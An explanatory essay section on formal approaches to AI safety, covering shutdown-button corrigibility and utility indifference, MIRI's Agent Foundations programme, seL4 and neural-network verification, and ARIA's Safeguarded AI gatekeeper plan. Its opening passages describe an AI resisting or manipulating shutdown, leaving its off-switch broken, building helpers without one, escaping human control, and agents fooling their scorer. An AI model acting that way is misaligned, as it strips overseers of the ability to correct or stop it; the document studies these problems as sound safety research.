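In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) considered making the AI indifferent to the button. In this example, the designers would add a bonus of 80 if someone presses it, so that the AI expects 100 either way. Disabling the button would now only leave it 3 worse off. The bonus has to be exact, because at 90 the AI would expect 110 from being shut down and would try to get someone to press the button.

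Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires that the AI have an incentive to keep the button working, which indifference doesn't provide. If the wire to the button breaks and repairing it would lower the AI's utility from 100 to 99, an indifferent AI leaves it broken. For the same reason, it might build a helper machine that has no button. Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent or cause a press, and passes the same behavior on to anything it builds. No proposal they examined met all of these conditions, and they left the problem "wide-open".

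*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the AI's final goal. If such an AI escaped human control and reached its own off switch, it would shut itself down, which would also warn its developers that it had become capable of escaping. Soares and colleagues had objected that an AI like this would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious. That seems plausible if the developers would be happy to turn the AI off at the first sign of trouble, but less so if it runs something people depend on.

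### The objection that values can be learned from data

Developers have given language models a working grasp of human values by training them on text and people's judgments, without using any of these results. The objection is therefore that solving the formal problems was unnecessary, or that systems solve them as they learn more. There is good evidence for this in the case of world models. In 2015 nobody knew how to write a program whose concept of a diamond would still apply after the program discovered quantum mechanics. A language model can now discuss a diamond as a gem, a carbon lattice or a quantum system and treat all three as the same object, though nobody wrote a rule for translating between them.

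Defenders can reasonably reply, though, that understanding what a diamond is differs from having diamonds as a goal. Training rewards whatever scores well. *MIRI's Approach* explains that a strong enough search for plans that get high scores from a box will probably find one that breaks the box open and changes the score. The essay's brute-force methods therefore assume that the box is indestructible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar when they tried to fool their scorer.

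*MIRI's Approach* also answers the objection that nobody will ever run these idealized algorithms. It argues that engineers might have gone a long way with neural networks without probability theory, but would have struggled to say what their systems could not learn. On this view, theory is for finding out where a design will fail, and it should apply to any design. The essay cites Turing, Kolmogorov and Shannon, who worked out the theory of computation, probability and chess before others put it to use. These are famous successes, however, and a fair comparison would also count theories that nobody ended up needing.

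The defenders' claim would be stronger if one of these theorems had exposed a flaw in a real system that testing had missed, but there is no well-known case of this. Realistic assumptions, such as that people are biased, are also very hard to formalize, so a theorem about a simple agent may not apply to a large network. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents*, a commenter who defended the 2013 work accepted that its value for building safe AI was "neither obvious nor certain". Whoever builds advanced AI might solve the successor problem along the way. The commenter still thought precise problems were rare and worth having, because a proof is much easier to check than a purely verbal argument.

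### Which problems depend on the design

Most of these problems have a general form that would arise with any powerful AI and a narrower form specific to a particular design. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the two forms as one problem.

| Problem | In any powerful AI | In particular designs |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values | Someone decides whose judgments shape the system | Turning everyone's wishes into one utility function |
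| Changing world model | Goals may carry over badly to unfamiliar things | Translating an explicit utility function into new terms |
| Trust in successors | Someone needs grounds to trust the next version | Löb's obstacle, for agents that act only on proofs |
| Unproved mathematics | The system has to guess at results it can't compute | None |
| Being part of the world | The system can affect its own hardware and training | The $5 and $10 error, for agents that choose by proof |
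| Accepting correction | Shutdown interrupts whatever the system is doing | Balancing utilities so that the AI is indifferent |

A company that trains a model on people's ratings has already decided whose values count by choosing the raters and writing their instructions. It has also decided whether to idealize people's judgments, and usually it takes them as they are after a few minutes' thought.

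Löb's obstacle comes from requiring proof, not from having a utility function. An agent with an explicit utility function and ordinary probabilities can avoid it, while an agent designed only to satisfy a safety rule will run into it if it must prove every step. Corrigibility is more closely tied to utility. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasizes that the 2015 results follow directly from maximizing expected utility and use no unusual ideas about agents. An AI that doesn't maximize anything might accept shutdown, though a trained system could show some of the same resistance if it had a habit of finishing tasks.

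Whether the narrower forms matter therefore depends partly on whether powerful AIs will come to act like utility maximizers. According to an old argument, they will. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a cent for each swap until it ran out of money, so a capable agent has a reason to make its preferences consistent. But consistency is a weak requirement, and almost any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can refer to the behavior itself. Even at MIRI, some people doubted the standard picture. In 2020 Demski wrote a post called "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions" and considered it a sign of a shift in the field's thinking.

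### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI made this kind of mathematics its main focus in 2013, under the name Agent Foundations. From 2017 to 2020 it prioritized a different, mostly secret set of projects that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described their aim in *2020 Updates and Strategy* as a new foundation for AI that people could align with human values, without relying on the kind of training that produces today's networks. He wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

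This statement was about the projects that began in 2017, although people sometimes quote it as a verdict on the problems in this section. MIRI continued to support Agent Foundations alongside those projects. Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and outsiders can't judge because MIRI published little of the work. One reason for giving up was that the work was moving too slowly to meet the deadline he thought the field had.

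The Agent Foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI then put policy and public communication ahead of research. GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made it seem more likely that companies could build dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. According to a note in the update, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting the technical problem. In December, MIRI (2024) stated that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", though it still supported some of this research.

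These statements are strong evidence that the programme was too slow to keep up with AI, because they come from the people with most reason to defend it. They are weaker evidence that the problems can't be solved. One reader of the 2024 update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee said that, in their personal view, the Agent Foundations team had been clearly worthwhile and its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

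The research continues on a small scale, mostly outside MIRI. Demski left the institute and looked for funding elsewhere before he and his co-authors released *Understanding Trust* in March 2025. They admit that developers are still far from being able to use such theorems as practical guidance.

Kosoy's work has moved furthest from the early emphasis on proof. Her "learning-theoretic agenda", which she set out in 2018, looks for guarantees about agents that learn from experience. A typical result is a regret bound, which limits how much an agent loses in total compared with one that knew the best strategy from the start. If the bound grows as the square root of the number of rounds, for example, an agent loses at most about 100 units over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so the limit on its average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy published such bounds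 for agents that plan for the worst case, as in the umbrella example. Kosoy hopes eventually to prove similar results about an AI that infers what its user wants. Such a theorem would combine learning values from data with a mathematical guarantee, but the existing bounds apply to abstract decision problems much simpler than the work of a language model.

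## What formal verification has proved, from the seL4 kernel to neural networks

The theorems in the last section are about idealized agents, but engineers have also proved a great deal about real software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished verifying in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept as small as possible. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly (instructions written directly for the processor).

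### From specification to code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a proof of functional correctness, which means that the C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification states what effect each request to the kernel has, without explaining how the kernel achieves it. It takes 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.
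2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and software translated it into Isabelle.
3. The C code is the real kernel, which programmers wrote by hand so that it would run fast. The team loaded it into Isabelle with a mathematical definition of what each C statement does.

They then proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. A detailed description refines a more abstract one if every step it allows matches a step the abstract one allows. Suppose the abstract specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, while the detailed one keeps a queue and runs whichever program is first. Proving refinement then requires proving that the first program in the queue is always ready. Together, the two refinements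 imply that the C code refines the abstract specification.

An invariant is a statement that must hold before and after every operation, such as "every program in the queue is ready." Proving one takes a lot of work because the proof has to cover every operation, including those in distant parts of the kernel that might break it. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the proof that links the two specifications.

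If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, get stuck in an endless loop or fall to a buffer overflow attack, even if the programs running on it are malicious. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) brings together later work, which added proofs that programs can't change or read data without permission. The proof about changing data took about seven person-months, because the team could prove the property for the short abstract specification, and the refinement proof meant it also held for the code. The team also showed that the machine code matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

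### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues give the effort for the kernel and its correctness proof in person-years:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Setting up the executable specification | 0.2 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
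| Proving that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The 2009 proof was 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers only 7,500 of the lines of C, which raises the ratio to nearly 27. The team expected that a similar kernel would take 8 person-years with the tools they now had, including 6 for the proof. The total is about twice the standard estimate for writing such a kernel without a proof.

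The abstract specification accounted for just over 1% of the effort. That figure understates the work of getting it right, because the first refinement proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of which involved design mistakes. Still, the team knew what a kernel should do, and most of the difficulty was in proving that theirs did it. Similarly, after five person-years, a 1970s attempt at UCLA to verify a version of Unix had finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code.

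Verification also revealed 144 defects in the C code, after student projects and an adaptation to another processor had revealed 16. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. For example, the hardware returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code checked for zero.

Some changes to the kernel took far more work than others. One new system call took a day to design and write, and updating the proof took less than a quarter of a person-month. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof. A proof about a neural network's weights could be even harder to maintain, since retraining can change all the weights at once.

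### Where the guarantee stops

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the guarantee to hold. The remaining assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, the hardware must behave as the model predicts, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets stay secret also leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something about another program from how long an operation takes.

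The problems have appeared in these assumptions. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. The foundation promotes seL4, so it isn't a neutral judge, but independent researchers found much the same with CompCert, a C compiler that also has a correctness proof. They searched for six years of processor time and found no program that its 2011 development version translated wrongly, although every other compiler they tested made such errors.

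A proof can also be correct about the wrong thing, as with Rabin's encryption system, an example from Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI. The system's public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message m, the sender squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder. Decrypting means finding a square root of that remainder, which Rabin proved is as hard as factoring n. With the tiny key n = 77, Rivest's attack could go like this:

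1. The attacker chooses 10 and squares it to get 100. Dividing by 77 leaves 23, which the attacker asks the user to decrypt.
2. The user knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can therefore find a square root of 23. There are four (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the user returns one of them.
3. If it is 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes.

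The attacker can also find a prime from the answer 45, but not from 10 or 67, so each attempt has about a 50% chance of success. The attack is consistent with Rabin's theorem and relies on the same fact, that anyone who can obtain square roots can factor n.

Muehlhauser adds that the theorem was conditional, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. An attacker may also be able to work out a key by measuring a computer's power use or radiation, which security proofs usually ignore. He sums up MIRI's position on safe AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and adds that without a proof it definitely won't. The first claim fits the evidence from cryptography well, but the second is much harder to support, since most useful software has no proof. Muehlhauser was, however, writing about a self-improving AI whose mistakes might be impossible to undo.

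Klein and colleagues anticipated a related complaint, that a proof about code only shows that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They accepted this but pointed out that their abstract specification uses simpler concepts than the C code and is a third of its size when both are written in the same notation. People can therefore read it and judge whether it describes the kernel they want. This answer depends on having a specification much simpler than the program, and it may not be possible to write one for human values.

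Errors in the proof itself are less of a worry when a machine checks it. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern repeats an estimate by an editor of *Mathematical Reviews* that perhaps half the proofs of new results were wrong, although most of the results were true. The estimate is anecdotal, and it concerns proofs that people wrote without a proof assistant.

### The usual property of a neural network

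The program that runs a neural network is fairly short, and engineers could verify it much as they verified seL4. But this would prove only that the computer multiplies and adds the weights correctly. Whether the network recognizes a stop sign depends on the weights, and nobody has formally defined which pictures contain a stop sign.

Researchers therefore usually try to prove something narrower, called local robustness. They take one input x, to which the network gives the answer c, and a small distance ε. The property is:

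For every input x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, the network's answer is c.

Here xᵢ is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each pixel may become lighter or darker by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The proof covers every combination of such changes, but only in the region around one image, and it doesn't show that c is the right answer.

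### How interval bounds work

The simplest method tracks ranges of numbers through the network. A common type of unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, one unit might compute u = ReLU(2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3.

- The sum is lowest when a is lowest and b is highest, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5.
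- It is highest when a is highest and b is lowest, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.
- Both results are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone and u lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

These bounds are exact, but the method loses accuracy at the next layer. Suppose a second unit computes v = ReLU(a + b), which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the network's output is u − v. From the two ranges alone, the output could be as low as 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 or as high as 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. But this range includes combinations of u and v that can never occur, because both depend on the same a and b. Since 2a − b and a + b are always positive here, the output equals (2a − b) − (a + b), or a − 2b, which lies between −0.2 and 0.4.

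The calculated range is 1.0 wide and the true range is 0.6 wide, so the bounds are about 1.7 times too wide. Each later layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and usually makes them wider. If ten layers each loosened the bounds by the same factor, the final range would be about 165 times too wide. Wide bounds never lead to a false proof, since the true range always lies inside them, but they are often too wide to settle the question.

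Suppose the safety rule is that the output must not fall below −0.3. The rule holds, but the lower bound of −0.4 is too loose to prove it. A verifier can split the problem, treating values of a below 0.5 separately from those above. The lower bounds are then −0.3 and −0.2, which are enough to prove the rule. Verifiers also use linear bounds, which track how each unit depends on the inputs and would find a − 2b in this example immediately.

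### Why the exact problem is so hard

The example was easy because neither sum could be negative. If a unit's sum can be positive or negative, an exact method may have to consider both cases, because ReLU passes on a positive sum but outputs zero for a negative one. With k such units there are up to 2^k combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Good verifiers rule out most combinations without examining them individually, but probably no method is fast for every network. Deciding whether some allowed input breaks the property is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed input by running the network, and that a verifier that was always fast could also quickly solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

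One of those problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x or y or not z". A network can represent true as 1 and false as 0. The unit ReLU(z − x − y) outputs 1 if x and y are false and z is true, the only case that breaks the condition, and 0 otherwise. Adding up one such unit for each condition gives a total of 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. Extra units can reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Deciding whether the total can be 0 therefore solves the original problem. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though, and many real networks are easier to verify.

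### What the verification competition shows

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. In the July 2025 round, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and has won every year since 2021, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*. The organizers scheduled the next round for July 2026.

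| Problem set | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | The answer stays the same throughout a region that contains a sentence and its rewordings |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to turn obeys a rule across a range of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | No change of up to 1/255 per pixel value alters the answer |
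| Image classification with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image do not alter the answer |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image do not alter the answer |

The best tool on each set of problems gets 100 points, whether it solved all of them or only a few, and the other tools are scored relative to it. A tool's final score therefore doesn't equal the share of problems it solved. The problems also aren't a random sample. For the transformers, the set's organizers removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack quickly found a counterexample. Each remaining image had a time limit of 100 seconds.

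A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One set includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier has only a two-dimensional space to search. Transformers are harder because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. To make the transformers manageable, their designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component. The resulting networks classified 60% to 62% of unaltered images correctly, so a proof of robustness could easily guarantee that a wrong answer stays the same.

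Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, but DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, has 671 billion parameters. That is about 4,900 times as many as VGGNet16 and roughly nine million times as many as the small transformers. Faster verifiers would narrow this gap, but researchers would also need a useful property to prove. Such a property is harder to define for text than for images, because changing "now" to "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas a slight change to a pixel barely alters a picture.

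The sentence problems show how researchers try to get around this. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny second network uses the list to classify the sentence, for instance as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. Researchers reword the sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier tries to prove that the tiny network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new rewording could produce a list outside the box.

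### Proofs written by AI

AI may remove much of the labor that made seL4 expensive. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Each language had a different set of problems, and Dafny and Verus search for much of the proof automatically, while Lean usually needs more detailed instructions. On an easier Dafny task, completing the proof for an existing program, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

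VERINA, another 2025 benchmark, tests code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 tasks in Lean. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4%, a correct specification for 51.0% and a successful proof for 3.6%. Later models probably do better on both benchmarks. But the problems are short and self-contained, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could find the 150 connected invariants of a kernel.

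Despite the low score for proofs, they are easier to automate than specifications. A proof assistant can reject bad proofs without human help, so a model can make thousands of attempts, and nobody has to trust the model when one succeeds. There is no equivalent check for a specification. VERINA can score specifications only because people had already written correct ones for comparison. AI can draft a specification and point out cases that its users forgot, but someone still has to decide whether it describes what they want.

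How much work AI could save depends on whether the hard part is the proof or the specification. If AI had done all the proving and tool-building for seL4, people would have spent 2.7 person-years on the project instead of 22.7. Automating proofs would help far less with a goal like "act on human values", because nobody knows how to write the specification.

Formal proofs could still make the ordinary software around an AI much safer. seL4's security proofs show that programs the kernel isolates can't alter one another's data, a useful kind of guarantee for testing dangerous agents. This guarantee requires no theory of values. But it applies only if engineers configure the system correctly, because even a verified kernel will allow any connection they leave open by mistake.

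## The plan for guaranteed safe AI and the British programme that funded it

The proofs about seL4 cover only what happens inside the computer. In 2023 and 2024, two overlapping groups of researchers proposed using proofs to limit what a powerful AI does in the outside world. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, put £59 million into a version of the plan.

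### No action without a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) observe that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. They therefore propose controlling the actions. Before a drone takes off or a DNA synthesizer starts, its hardware would check a proof that the action obeys a formal rule. The AI requesting the action could be unreadable, or even hostile, because no amount of intelligence lets it prove something false. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one may be very hard, and one program that checks proofs in ordinary mathematics is only 300 lines long.

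The plan divides the work like this:

1. AI discovers the knowledge and algorithms that a task needs. Neural networks learn well, so they do this part.
2. People write the specification, with AI helping them to notice what they left out.
3. AI turns what it has learned into ordinary code and attaches a proof that the code meets the specification. George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in the 1990s.
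4. Tamper-resistant hardware checks the proof and refuses to run code without a valid one. AI has no part in writing the checker.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI tools would study a trained neural network and extract its algorithms. They expect that the finished code will generally not be a neural network, because networks are too messy to verify. Extracting the algorithms is probably the weakest step, since a language model's abilities may have no description much shorter than its weights.

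They call their plan the only path to controllable AGI, based on Gödel's completeness theorem. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation satisfies the axioms and violates the property, and a powerful AI may find it. The argument works for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but it is much weaker for a physical object. If the axioms for a vault leave out the strength of steel, nobody can prove from them that the door will hold, but it may hold anyway. A proof can also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The lack of a proof is therefore a good reason to suspect a flaw, but it doesn't show that there is one.

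The plan also needs nearly everyone to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard under which all sufficiently powerful hardware would run only code that comes with a proof, much as regulators keep untested drugs off the market.

### The three parts, in a power grid

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 others, including Tegmark and Omohundro, generalises the idea. A world model describes the effects of the AI's actions, a specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI or its output against both. The deployed system can be a neural network.

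The paper lists power grids among the systems worth protecting. Suppose an AI controls a large bank of batteries on a grid that should run at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency drops when demand exceeds supply and rises in the opposite case. Once a second, the AI corrects it by charging or discharging the batteries. The numbers are invented, and a real grid has many more variables.

| Part | Who writes it | Content |
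|---|---|---|
| World model | Grid engineers, perhaps from an AI's draft | The next deviation from 50 Hz is the present one plus the batteries' correction plus a disturbance of at most 0.1 Hz |
| Specification | The grid operator and the regulator | The deviation never exceeds 0.5 Hz |
| Controller | AI developers, by any method | A neural network that chooses the correction |
| Proof | An AI | The argument below |
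| Proof checker | People | A small program that accepts or rejects the proof |

The proof could go as follows:

1. Suppose the deviation is now at most 0.3 Hz in either direction.
2. For every starting value in that range, the network's correction brings the deviation to 0.2 Hz or less. A verifier can establish this with interval bounds and splitting.
3. The disturbance adds at most 0.1 Hz, so the deviation is again at most 0.3 Hz.
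4. The same argument applies to the next second and every later one, so a grid that starts within 0.3 Hz never reaches 0.5 Hz.

Checking a single second therefore covers years of operation. On a real grid, the hard part is finding an equivalent of the 0.3 Hz range. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann suggests training a second neural network to find one. The result, called a neural certificate, is much easier to check than to find.

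The guarantee depends on disturbances staying within the 0.1 Hz limit. If a power station failure caused a disturbance of 0.25 Hz, the deviation could reach 0.45 Hz. The model rules out any reading above 0.3 Hz, so a monitor would detect that the model was wrong and could hand control to a simpler backup that disconnects some customers. A disturbance of 0.4 Hz could push the deviation to 0.6 Hz before the backup had time to act. Engineers could allow for disturbances of up to 0.3 Hz from the start, but the batteries would have to be three times as powerful.

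*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses a formula for this kind of error that has the same form as Yudkowsky's calculation about repeated rewrites. The guarantee holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the highest chance that the model is wrong at any one step. At one step per second, a year has about 31.5 million steps. If ε is one in a billion, the guarantee has at least a 97% chance of lasting the year, but if ε is one in ten million, the minimum falls to 4%. Even with the larger ε, the minimum for a single day is 99%, which is one reason the paper suggests approving a system for a limited time and then checking it again. However, somebody has to estimate ε from experience, so the final probability depends partly on measurement.

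### Limits on harm instead of human values

The plan is neutral on the route to advanced AI because the verifier needs only the controller or its output. It requires formal work before anyone deploys a powerful system, but much less than MIRI had in mind, because it formalizes only limits on harm. It also requires a specification that the AI can satisfy completely. A controller that keeps the deviation below 0.5 Hz fully satisfies the rule, whereas one that maximized stability might shut down factories to make demand more predictable.

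A controller could obey even this small rule by disconnecting every customer, so the specification needs a second rule about supplying electricity, and perhaps a third about hospitals. Engineers can write such rules if someone foresees the need for them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks specifications from level 0, which is no specification at all, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Useful work can begin at level 3, with hand-written rules for limited properties. A specification for a general assistant is much harder to write. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of the lives of the people who ask. One option in the paper is to forbid only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree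 about what counts as harm, so specifying a general assistant involves much of the problem of human values that the plan avoids when it is applied to a power grid.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of both papers. He thought formal methods would remain useful for software but would not soon produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats.

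His first objection was that engineers can prove claims about programs but can only estimate how the world will behave. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

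Omohundro replied that the world has five million bridges and that people rightly trust them. He said engineers know which equations apply to a bridge and when, and could write their rules in Lean, so that every design by an AI came with a proof that it followed them. Another participant answered that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and he wanted proofs against every attack that a specified class of adversaries could make. When the discussion turned to the container ship that lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, he accepted that engineers cannot prevent all physical failures and can only bound their probability and limit the damage.

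That brings him close to Dickson, since a bound on how often generators fail has to come from records of generators. This is good enough for a power grid, because operators have long records. But a hostile AI might look for gaps in the model, and past failure rates are a poor guide to what it would find.

Dickson also argued that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he wrote, someone would have to simulate a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro later replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed such simulations. In their proposal, a safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesizer would only have to prove that it makes nothing else.

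This is a good answer for the synthesizer, because comparing a sequence with a list is an ordinary software problem. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote, also describes the kind of system Dickson criticized, an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. With a list, the board has to make that judgment, and researchers would have to wait for it to approve each new sequence. The same approach would not work for a chatbot, because nobody can list all the harmless conversations.

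The paper already contains several replies to the general complaint. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can allow people to do anything within a certain range, and the proof must then hold in every case. This works well for a power grid, because wiring limits how much power a household can draw. But a person could do almost anything after reading a chatbot's answer, including something terrible, so requiring a proof that covers every case would rule out nearly every useful answer.

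Another reply is that an AI has to predict the world well to be dangerous, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This inference is doubtful, because an attacker only has to know enough to find one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

Another objection was that much of the necessary data is missing. When Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that rate would take more than a million petabytes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states in a footnote that even perfect physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, and it recommends cautious inference from observations. Dickson reasonably complained that obtaining such data is often the most expensive part of modeling and deserved more than a footnote. The objection is weak for frequency control, where instruments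 measure the frequency continuously, but very strong for anything that depends on the state of a particular body or mind.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do most of the hard work. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs, but he saw little sign that it would soon help with models and specifications. Human experts had spent millions of hours on such models without coming close to what the plan needs, so he doubted that human-level AI would change much. Omohundro pointed to language models that translate textbooks and design rules into formal statements. Language models can help write models faster where engineers already have the knowledge, as they do for grids and bridges, but they can't supply biology that nobody has discovered.

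Finally, Dickson asked how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. The buyer of a synthesizer can't inspect every transistor, and the user of a chatbot can't see which system is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, so that it can no longer pass as the approved device. The problem is small for a grid operator that owns its computers and can inspect them. It is greatest between rival companies or countries, where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggested that proofs might make agreements possible with very little trust. Ammann, who co-wrote that paper, now lists this problem among those that need further work.

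### What ARIA set out to do

ARIA announced its research area in November 2023. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, based it on three beliefs:

- Future AI could transform or threaten civilization, so people need new ways to certify that it is safe.
- Testing will not be reliable enough for this, because AI may exploit situations beyond human experience. Mathematical proof is a promising alternative that few researchers have explored.
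- People will eventually be able to build models, open to human inspection, that comprehensively describe the physical and social conditions of human flourishing.

Dickson's objections apply mainly to the third belief, which is by far the most ambitious. In an early description, ARIA imagined using AI to model and control "everything from the electricity grid to our immune systems". But Dalrymple conceded that formally verifying a fully general AI "may be impossible". He proposed instead using such an AI to write specifications and then solutions that people could certify, one task at a time.

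In February 2024, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme, which began in the middle of that year and will run until the end of 2027. One part would build mathematical tools, a second would develop machine learning to use them, and a third would apply both to physical systems such as energy networks. The central product was to be a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI's output through only with a safety guarantee. ARIA hoped that working examples would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

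### How the programme changed

| Date | Change | ARIA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Canceled the £18 million machine-learning award and expanded the tools | Leading AI models had improved faster than expected |
| First half of 2026 | Dropped the second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity | High-risk AI was becoming openly available, and the need in cybersecurity was most urgent |
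| May 2026 | Gave up the aim of early agreement on gatekeepers and chose to make society more resilient | Timely international agreement had become less likely |
| August 2026 | Moved the research area into Trust Everything, Everywhere | An "evolution" of its research portfolio |

The canceled award, about 30% of the budget, would have paid a nonprofit to develop specialized AI from early 2026 to the end of 2027. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected many of the same abilities to arrive soon by default. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. The cancellation is a small piece of evidence for scaling, because a well-funded project with a strong theoretical plan concluded that general models from large companies would probably overtake any specialized model it could train.

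The second change reveals more about the safety plan. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available." A gatekeeper protects people only from an AI that has to pass through it, so a proof about a power-grid controller offers no protection from a dangerous model that anyone can download and run without a gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro had planned to prevent this with their global hardware standard, but ARIA no longer expects that kind of agreement in time. It now wants to strengthen likely targets, which their owners can do without waiting for other companies or countries.

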